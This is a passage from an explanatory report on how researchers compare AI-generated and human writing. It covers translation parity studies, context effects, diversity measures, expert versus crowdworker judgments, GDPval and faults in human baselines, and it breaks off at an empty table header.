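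| New professional translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the test set | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

If the researchers had used only the supplied translation, the machine would have won by seven points instead of tying. They also said that parity did not mean the system was better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects. But their raters had judged every sentence in isolation.

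In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether raters' preferences change when they see whole articles instead of single sentences. They hired professional translators to compare Microsoft's translations with the new professional ones in both formats. The articles averaged about eight sentences. Four raters saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the English and chose the better text. The researchers randomised which translation appeared on which side and included control pairs in which they had scrambled the words of one translation.

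| Question | Text shown | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

With ties counted as half a win, the machine's win rate for meaning fell from 54% on sentences to 42.5% on articles. Only the human translators' lead on articles was statistically significant.

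The researchers then looked at articles where raters were split on the individual sentences but strongly preferred the human version of the whole article. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who saw only one of these sentences, without the Chinese source, would have had no reason to object to the name.

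These examples show that inconsistent names cause at least some of the difference, but context also helps raters understand ambiguous sentences and spot mistranslated words. Even a preference between whole documents is holistic, so it can't be read as a score for cohesion.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were human translations from English, made for the test set. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier for a machine to translate. By one measure, the vocabulary of the original Chinese was 13% more varied than that of the translated Chinese.

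Five bilingual raters, two of them professional translators, ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 documents. They worked through each document in order and could see the source sentences before and after the current one. The rankings yielded 6,675 pairwise judgments. The human translations scored significantly higher than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but on text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher and the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the ratings from Microsoft's own study.

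This second study did not compare judgments with and without context, so it cannot show how much context contributed. Läubli and colleagues made that comparison using only articles originally written in Chinese, so the source language cannot explain their result.

### How far the document effect extends

The 2018 experiment was small. The researchers had to discard some sentence ratings because the raters had already seen the same text in an article, so only two people's sentence ratings remained for each question.

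A later test, reported in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), also gave a less clear result. It compared Microsoft's machine translation with a newly commissioned professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily to make the English read well. Raters who judged meaning preferred the machine translation for 34.6% of sentences and 41.0% of whole articles, and the human translation for 46.6% and 50.0%. Both shares were higher for articles because there were fewer ties. With ties left out, the machine's share hardly changed (43% and 45%), so showing whole documents does not always help the human translator.

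Results from another language pair support the original finding. In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2018 competition, an English–Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference. In 2019, the organisers used only texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document. The human translation then scored significantly higher than the same system. The human lead in standardised scores was 11–22% when raters judged isolated sentences, 24% for sentences in context and 39% for whole documents.

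None of this measures the gap between people and current models. Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence without seeing the others, so it could keep a name consistent only by chance. A current language model can read a whole article before translating it. In Haq and colleagues' 2025 study, crowdworkers ranked a human translation below those of every machine system, though they seemed to have trouble telling human and machine translations apart.

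Judging whole documents costs more than judging single sentences because raters have to read more text for each judgment, about eight times as much for an eight-sentence article. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a precise estimate of sentence quality and a less precise estimate of how well whole texts work.

### Measuring cohesion directly

One method tracks the people and things a text mentions. Jurafsky and Martin describe theories in which a text is more coherent if neighbouring sentences stay on the same subject. A common version uses an entity grid, which records the role each person or thing plays in each sentence. Here is a simplified grid for Summary B of the Harwick article, in which the council votes to close the pool, officials say it cannot afford a new roof, and 400 children who take lessons "there" must travel to Denby:

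| Sentence | Council | Pool | Officials | Roof | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | subject | object | – | – | – |
| 2 | subject ("it") | – | subject | object | – |
| 3 | – | other ("there") | – | – | subject |

The council connects the first two sentences. The second and third have nothing in common, so readers must go back to the first to find out what "there" means.

The grid doesn't record links that readers infer. Summary A reports first that Harwick is losing its pool and then that residents can suggest a replacement. The two sentences share no entity, but most readers will assume that the residents live in Harwick. The grid also can't show whether a pronoun is correct. In one of the 2020 study's examples, Microsoft's system used "his family" and then "their parents" when referring to Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. If it had used "he" throughout, the grid would have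 shown perfect continuity.

Counting connectives such as "because" and "although" is simpler, but it misses relationships that no connective marks. Jurafsky and Martin report that explicit connectives mark only 47% of the relationships between statements in a large English collection, and 22% in a Chinese one. A translator from Chinese therefore often has to decide whether to add a connective for English readers. Counting also includes pointless connectives, such as the "so" in the example about the towel.

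Researchers can also list every translation of a recurring name or technical term. This would reveal the app with three names, but it would miss a wrong name used consistently and could penalise a writer for ordinary variation between "the pool" and "Mill Lane".

A bilingual reader can catch more of these problems by marking errors with the whole document in view. For the 2020 study, one of the researchers did this for 150 sentences in three translations without knowing which was which. The table gives the number of sentences with at least one error of each type.

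| Error | First professional | Second professional | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Apparent only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The machine made the most errors that were apparent only in context, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. They also understate the problem, because Läubli and colleagues used this category only for errors that did not clearly fit another, and counted some inconsistent names under "wrong name" instead. Marking errors takes a skilled reader, and only one person did it here. Error counts also don't show where a writer links ideas especially well.

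### Variety across outputs

Suppose a model opens every summary of a council decision with a sentence about a child, and 70% of raters prefer this opening to the reference's. The model then wins 70% of comparisons. A newsletter subscriber who reads a hundred of these summaries may be sick of them, but raters can't see the repetition in any single comparison. If raters always preferred the pattern, the model could win every comparison despite the repetition.

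A rater who judges many pairs might notice that the model's texts resemble each other and start to choose the reference. Researchers could look for this by comparing each rater's early and late choices, although tiredness could also change those choices. They could instead show raters ten texts from each source at once, but raters would have to read much more.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed HUSE, a measure that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities. The ideal score is twice the error rate of the best possible guesser, who must say whether a text came from a person or the model when both are equally likely. It is 1 if the two sources are indistinguishable, because the guesser is wrong half the time, and 0 if the guesser is always right.

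For example, suppose that people write each of four good headlines for an article 25% of the time, and that the model always writes the first. A rater who sees one headline can't tell who wrote it, since people write all four. A guesser who knows that the model always writes the first headline does much better by answering "model" for that one and "person" for the others. This guesser is wrong only when a person writes the first headline, which is 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the time, so the score is 0.25.

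Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best possible guess about whether a person or the model wrote a text requires only two numbers, how likely the model is to write it and how likely a person is to write it. The first comes from the model. To estimate the second, they averaged 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how "typical" each text was. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences occurred.

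They then collected 100 human texts and 100 model texts for each test. A simple program guessed the source of each text from the 16 others with the most similar pairs of numbers, and HUSE is twice its error rate. Repeating the procedure with the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The variety score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

If adding the model's probabilities makes guessing much easier, HUSE falls well below HUSE-Q and the variety score is low.

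The researchers used this to study temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next words. At a temperature of *t*, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At 0.7, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

| Task | Temperature | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Variety (HUSE-D) | Combined (HUSE) |
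|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

By human ratings alone, both models were far better at the lower temperature. At 0.7, someone using only the ratings to guess whether a person or the model wrote each headline would be wrong 46% of the time, close to chance. With the model's probabilities as well, the error rate was 13%. In one case, a person wrote that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "shake up front office". Crowdworkers gave this headline and the model's plainer one the same average rating, but the model was extremely unlikely to produce the human phrase.

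HUSE is a limited test of writing quality because its raters judge how typical a text is, not whether they prefer it, so they may give a brilliant but unusual sentence a low rating. A model that wrote better than its references would also be easy to distinguish from them and could score badly. Researchers need access to the model's probabilities, which the developers of commercial models may not provide. A low score shows that the model's text differs from human text, but a high score may only mean that the program failed to find the difference.

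### Preference training and sameness

Training on preferences can reduce variety, because the reward model scores one output at a time and gives no credit for doing something different next time. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by changing the reward for a summary *y* of a post *x* to

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log[*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y* | *x*)],

where *r* is the reward model's score, *p*<sub>old</sub> is the summary's probability under the original imitation-trained model, *p*<sub>new</sub> is its probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary earns less if the new model has become much more likely to write it than the old one was. One purpose was to stop the model from "collapsing to a single mode", or producing the same kind of output every time.

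For the final human evaluations, however, the researchers set the temperature to 0, which they had found worked better than higher temperatures. At 0, a model always picks its most likely next word, so it writes the same summary every time it is given the same post. OpenAI's well-known win rates therefore come from a setting with no variety for any one post. That is reasonable for summaries, since a reader needs only one, but it would be a serious fault in a tool that suggests ten openings for a story.

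Evidence about sameness in newer models is less direct. Liu and colleagues found that recent models keep close to the order of the source, and Bakshi and colleagues suggested that related models give similar answers. Both results hint at sameness, but neither study measured how much a model's outputs vary for the same input. A developer can check this by running the model several times on the same input and comparing the results.

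## Do experts choose the same winner as crowdworkers?

Experts often choose a different winner than crowdworkers do. When researchers have shown the same texts to experts and to other raters, the experts have sometimes preferred the human text while the others saw little difference or preferred the model's. In other tests, both groups picked the same winner, which in some recent tests was the model.

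Experts may disagree with other raters because they know more or because their tastes differ. An accountant might reject a report because a total is wrong, and anyone who redid the sum would have to agree. A novelist might reject a story because it is full of clichés, but a reader who enjoys it isn't making a mistake. The novelist's opinion should therefore decide the matter only if the story was meant for readers with similar tastes.

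### Professional translators

People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they can't judge its accuracy. Microsoft's 2018 claim to have matched human translators relied on ratings from bilingual crowdworkers. Läubli and colleagues objected that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested older translation systems, so the findings might not apply to better ones.

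Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this with translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation. The source texts were news articles, divided into 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. For each language pair, the researchers compared ten translations, of which three were human for German and two for English. They collected new judgments in three ways:

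1. Crowdworkers scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar).
2. Six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale.
3. Six other professionals for each pair marked the errors in every segment, up to a maximum of five.

In the third method, lower scores are better. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, added 5 points to a segment's score, and a minor one added 1. Minor punctuation errors added only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. A segment with one major mistranslation and two clumsy phrases would score 7.

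The table shows the main results, with each translation's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers (0 to 6) | Professionals (0 to 6) | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | |
| First human | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Second human | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
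| *Chinese to English* | | | |
| First human | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Second human | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| Crowdworkers' favourite machine | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |

For German, crowdworkers and professionals chose the same winner. The best human translation led the best machine by 0.20 points among crowdworkers and by 1.21 among professionals. For English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine.

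The crowdworkers' English ranking more likely reflects a failure to tell the translations apart than a preference for machine translation. All ten averages fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and the top machine translation scored only 0.02 higher than the better human one. Professionals and crowdworkers used the same scale, so the difference between their results probably comes mainly from the raters. However, three professionals but only one crowdworker scored each segment, so the crowdworkers' averages are also less precise.

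Linguists produced the human paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Crowdworkers ranked it below two machine systems, but professionals ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues think this supports the idea that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. OpenAI's researchers had suspected a similar shortcut in 2019, when their raters favoured copied summaries.

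Professional experience doesn't guarantee a careful judgment. The conference's own raters for German were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers, and they ranked the paraphrase last of the ten. They scored segments from 0 to 100, and after quality control the organisers had less than half a rating per segment on average. Raters who have to mark errors must justify a low score, which makes it harder for them to penalise a translation merely for being free.

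The errors that experts mark are also stronger evidence than a bare preference, because another translator can check each one. In German, the machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslations as the two ordinary human translations did. The human translators did worse on one type of error, adding material that wasn't in the source.

These machines date from 2020, so the results can't show whether professionals would still prefer human translations to those of current models.

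### English teachers and short stories

Raters have no source text to check a story against. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared ratings by Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers of stories written for 200 prompts. Reddit users wrote the human stories, and GPT-2 wrote the others after training on similar stories. The researchers cut every story to 150 words or fewer. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was.

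Separate groups of workers rated the human and GPT-2 stories, seeing one story at a time. Another group rated the two stories for each prompt side by side. The teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. The table shows how far the human stories' average score exceeded GPT-2's. For the workers who saw single stories, the human stories' score is the mean from three groups who rated them on different days.

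| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Workers, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's. On one of the three days, they even rated the human stories slightly lower for grammar. When the stories were shown side by side, workers agreed with the teachers that the human ones were more coherent, relevant and enjoyable, with gaps about two thirds as large as the teachers'. Showing the texts together therefore recovered much of the difference that the teachers found. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories rate them more generously, and that seeing a human story beside the machine's corrects this.

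Many workers were also rushing. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds per story, whereas the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers, not much more than the $144 it cost with the workers.

The teachers were less reliable when rating enjoyment, on which they agreed no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). When two of them met to re-rate 60 stories on which they had disagreed about the other qualities, one of them changed their own earlier score in about 20% of cases. Three other teachers, hired through Upwork, also rated the human stories higher for coherence, relevance and enjoyment. But GPT-2 often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, and newer models rarely give raters such an obvious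 reason to choose the human text.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. It also cites a recommendation that experts judge whether a summary is useful and free of repetition, while crowdworkers can rate other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

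### Trained writers and literary prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested newer models against much stronger writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual postgraduate degree in creative writing. These writers earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They had no time limit and received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of the required content.

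The researchers obtained the AI excerpts in two ways:

- *Prompting:* GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and samples as the writers, for 50 authors.
- *Fine-tuning:* the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They left out the passages that the writers' assignments were based on.

Three of the MFA writers and about 20 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific judged each pair of excerpts. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The judges didn't know which excerpt came from a model, and the researchers randomised which side each excerpt appeared on. The judges chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate question, read a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt that better captured its style.

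Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. If the AI's win rate is *p*, the ratio is [*p*/(1 − *p*)]². The experts' ratio of 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned excerpts therefore means a win rate of 74%, and not the 89% that ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would imply. Converted in this way, the AI's win rates were approximately:

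| AI excerpts | Question | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, while general readers modestly preferred the AI's. Both groups preferred the AI's excerpts after it was fine-tuned. The experts' preference for the writing was fairly weak, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%, but they clearly thought the fine-tuned model imitated the authors better than their fellow writers had.

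The experts may have been reacting to typical signs of AI writing. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts chose prompted excerpts less often when the detector scored them as more likely to be machine-written, while general readers did not penalise them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices, so most of what the experts disliked remains unexplained. Although the test was blind, some experts may have recognised AI writing and rejected it for that reason.

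Besides adding fine-tuning, the second condition used fewer authors and only one of the three models. It also gave the model much more of each author's work than the human writers had in their instructions. For each author, the researchers paired only one excerpt from a fine-tuned model with three human ones, so the results depend on 30 AI texts.

The researchers also report that fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors they imitated. That count pools both groups of readers, and general readers supplied seven of every eight judgments, so it mostly reflects their preferences. The human competitors were writers imitating authors such as Atwood or Han. The study gives good evidence that a model can win at short imitations, even when trained writers are the judges, but it didn't test original work or whole books.

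### Readers of poetry

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, studied only non-experts. They used poems by well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and imitations by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether each of ten poems was written by a human or by AI, and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In the second experiment, people rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

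The researchers suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis responded with an essay titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both could be right, because a poem can be easy to enjoy and still seem banal to someone who has read a lot of poetry. The study didn't have a group of experts rate the same poems, so it can't show how much expertise would have changed the result.

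### Professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test on professional work, uses experts as both writers and judges. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to consult, and a deliverable, which is a finished product such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Most of the published results come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public.

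Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's deliverable with the professional's. They see the request and its files but aren't told who made each deliverable, and they explain their choices. For the main results, each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Despite their expertise and an extra hour, the experts often disagreed with one another. The researchers scored each judgment as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional won. They defined agreement between two graders with scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> as 1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|, so a tie and a win count as half in agreement. The average was 71%. Two graders who answered at random would average at least 50%, so correcting for chance in the same way as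 kappa would give at most about 0.42. OpenAI's summarization researchers had agreed with one another about as often on much shorter texts, although the measures differ slightly.

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its deliverable at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The rates differed widely by file type. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), models lagged far behind people on plain text, while PDFs, spreadsheets and a miscellaneous category made up more than 80% of deliverables. An overall rate could therefore be a poor measure of how well a model writes.

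The Decoder suggests that neat layout and strong visuals swayed the graders even when the content was no better. OpenAI gives no explanation, and the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations. But other results in the study show that appearance mattered. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layout and avoid unnecessary words, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions eliminated stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Experts were right to object to the squares, because a client would object to them too.

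### Newer models on GDPval

Models have improved quickly on this test. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals 70.9% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave these rates of wins or ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

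These rates include ties, and the public leaderboard has a separate measure for wins alone, as Epoch AI explains. But ties can't plausibly explain GPT-5.5's lead. Graders preferred the professional's work in only 15.1% of comparisons, so the two sides would be level only if the model also won 15.1% and nearly 70% were ties. On these tasks, experts now favour the model much as crowdworkers often do on simpler ones.

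OpenAI both runs the test and competes in it, and any developer could have used the 220 public tasks to prepare a model for this kind of work. Neither is a good reason to dismiss a rise of this size, especially as a competitor's model led the first results and another scored above 80% in April.

There is less evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with people. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes many professional tests but no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis ran an adapted version, GDPval-AA v2, but it ranks models against one another and doesn't show how they compare with professionals. Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons between them. Astra also took far fewer steps per task (24 against 45), so it may simply have done less work.

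### What expert graders can't fix

GDPval avoids several weaknesses of earlier tests, though some problems remain. Its reference writers knew the job and had the same task as the model, as did the freelancers whose news summaries tied with GPT-3's. Its graders can recognise mistakes that an outsider would miss, and they have the source files and the time to use them.

On each task, each model is compared with the work of one professional, who may have had a bad day or taken an unusual approach. A 50% win rate against one professional is also weak evidence of how the model compares with the best work people can do. If five professionals and a model did the same task, and all six were equally good on average and equally variable, the model would have a 50% chance of beating any one professional but only a one-in-six chance of producing the best work.

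Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude excelled in appearance and GPT-5 in accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude won more often overall. Favoring appearance over accuracy may be reasonable for a sales presentation but not for a tax return, and a single win rate combines both kinds of task.

The researchers asked other experts to re-rate deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. In about half of the new ratings, the experts judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in about 29% they judged it bad or worse. That 29% includes roughly 3% judged catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5 should have won. Those cases can't simply be added to its win rate, because the researchers didn't re-examine its wins, and new graders would probably have overturned some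 of those too.

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks, while experts took 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. A grader can check the main conclusions and some of the figures in that time, but can't redo the work. The grader could miss an error deep in a spreadsheet, particularly if the rest looks professional.

The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the content, so clues to each model's identity remained. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who uses these products at work might recognise the models more easily than a crowdworker would.

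### When ordinary readers should decide

For a text meant to please general readers, those readers' choice may be the right measure. A publisher of popular fiction needs to know what its customers enjoy, and it can't learn that from the MFA writers' dislike of prompted AI prose. If most of a newsletter's subscribers find one summary clearer, an editor who prefers the other is not a better judge of what is clear to them.

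Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their college-educated readers resemble the people who buy books. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. These are large samples of the relevant kind of reader, but they measure reactions to short, unattributed passages. Someone who buys a novel spends hours with it and usually knows who wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their readers might have chosen differently if they had known which excerpts were AI-generated.

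General readers' agreement with one another was also barely above chance when they chose the better-written of two excerpts, one by a human and one from a prompted AI. Their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. A publisher could reasonably conclude that there is a market for both kinds of writing.

Readers are authorities on what they like and understand, but not on facts they can't check, such as whether the Harwick children will go to Denby.

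## What would show that a model writes better than people?

Anyone who claims that a model writes better than people has to say which people, how much time and help they had, what they were writing and which qualities count. Without those details, nobody can design a test that could prove the claim wrong.

### Which people, and under what conditions

In chess, "superhuman" has a clear meaning because IBM tested its Deep Blue computer against Garry Kasparov, one of the best players ever. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, contrast this with language research, where developers often estimate human performance loosely and then treat it as a fixed level to beat. The same word can cover several claims, each of which needs a different comparison:

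| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Better than most adults | A broad sample of adults |
| Better than the average professional | Several professionals with the same brief as the model |
| Better than the best professionals | The strongest writers from an earlier round, on new tasks |
| Better than anyone alive | No sample of writers can settle this |

A model can win most of its comparisons overall and still do worse than some of the writers. Suppose it is compared equally often with five professional writers, and wins 75% of comparisons with each of three and 37.5% with each of the other two. Its overall win rate is 60%, but raters usually prefer the texts of those two writers to the model's.

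Researchers can report the share of people whom a system outperforms. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose this for tests of general mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the system. They prefer a high percentile to the top human score as a target, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. For writing, such a sample would be too easy to beat, since most adults have never had to summarise a law or a medical trial. To support a claim about professional writing, researchers would need to compare the system with professional writers.

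Those writers also need a realistic amount of time. *ReLay* (2026) cites research showing that medical writers spend more than 165 minutes on average on one plain-language summary. If a model beats writers who had only ten minutes, that doesn't show it would beat them if they had enough time. The writers should also be able to search the web if the model can. If they can use AI, the test compares the model with a person and a model working together.

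"Better" is a stronger claim than "no worse". *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new product falls short of the old one by more than a margin set in advance. A model can pass such a trial without writing better than people. The human summaries may also be a low standard, since the researchers say that published summaries of this kind are generally difficult to read.

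### Faults in human baselines

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do the task that the model did. Declerck and colleagues examined the baselines behind claims that models had surpassed people at understanding language. Their examples come from reading tests with fixed answers, but most of the faults could occur in a writing test too:

- *Different questions.* In one test, the systems answered every question, while people answered a sample of 100, or about 3% of the total.
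- *Low pay.* Crowdworkers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, which may help explain why systems did so much better.
- *Wrong answers in the key.* One item marks "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. A model may learn such quirks from similar training examples, but a person can only guess.
- *Different arithmetic.* Some baselines average people's individual scores, and others take a majority vote of five people, which usually gives a higher score.

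Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence either that the models of the time were superhuman or that people were still better. They recommend training and paying participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers so that readers can work out how the best and worst did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, similarly asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use.

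### *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published one of the largest recent comparisons of human and machine summaries. They used five datasets with much longer or more varied sources than the news articles in most earlier studies:

| Dataset | Source | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Plot synopsis by an editor |
| SciNews | Scientific papers | News article for general readers |
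| DiverseSumm | Several news articles on one event | Combined summary |
| VISTA | Videos of scientific talks | Abstract of the paper |
| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | Official summary |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 summarised the same sources. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters saw the human reference and the five machine summaries in random order, without knowing that one was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

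The researchers chose these raters by comparing their scores with experts' scores. Five experts with doctorates first scored 20 items each in their own fields. Of 787 candidates recruited through Prolific, only 167 gave scores that correlated with an expert's at 0.65 or more on all four properties.

Raters ranked the human reference above a model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The human references led every model on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude led on coherence. On conciseness, only the difference between the human references and Gemini was statistically significant.

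The researchers also had the five models judge the summaries. With each model's judgments of its own summaries excluded, the models ranked the human reference first in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Including those judgments reduced but did not eliminate the human references' leads on informativeness and faithfulness.

To check facts, Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and look for evidence for each one. With both the source and the web as evidence, the human references scored higher than the models' summaries by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the source, the references scored about 0.06 higher on four datasets but 0.05 lower on SciNews, where the journalists often added background that isn't in the source paper.

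The web results may make the human references look more accurate than they are. Most of the references are public, so a search for evidence could find the reference itself or a text based on it, which would confirm its claims. All four methods also used GPT-5.4 as the checker. The source-only lead on four datasets is harder to dismiss.

The human summaries also had a more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more descriptive detail for each noun. These are differences in style, and a reader might reasonably prefer the simpler sentences.

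### New summaries for the same brief

The models might have seen the published references in training, and the people who wrote those references had not worked from the models' instructions. Liu and colleagues therefore paid 81 Prolific workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The workers got the same detailed instructions as the models and up to two hours per summary. They could consult books and websites but not AI tools.

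The table shows how far people led the average of the five models on the same 24 sources, in points on the five-point scale.

| Dataset | Informativeness: published reference | Informativeness: new summary | Faithfulness: published reference | Faithfulness: new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
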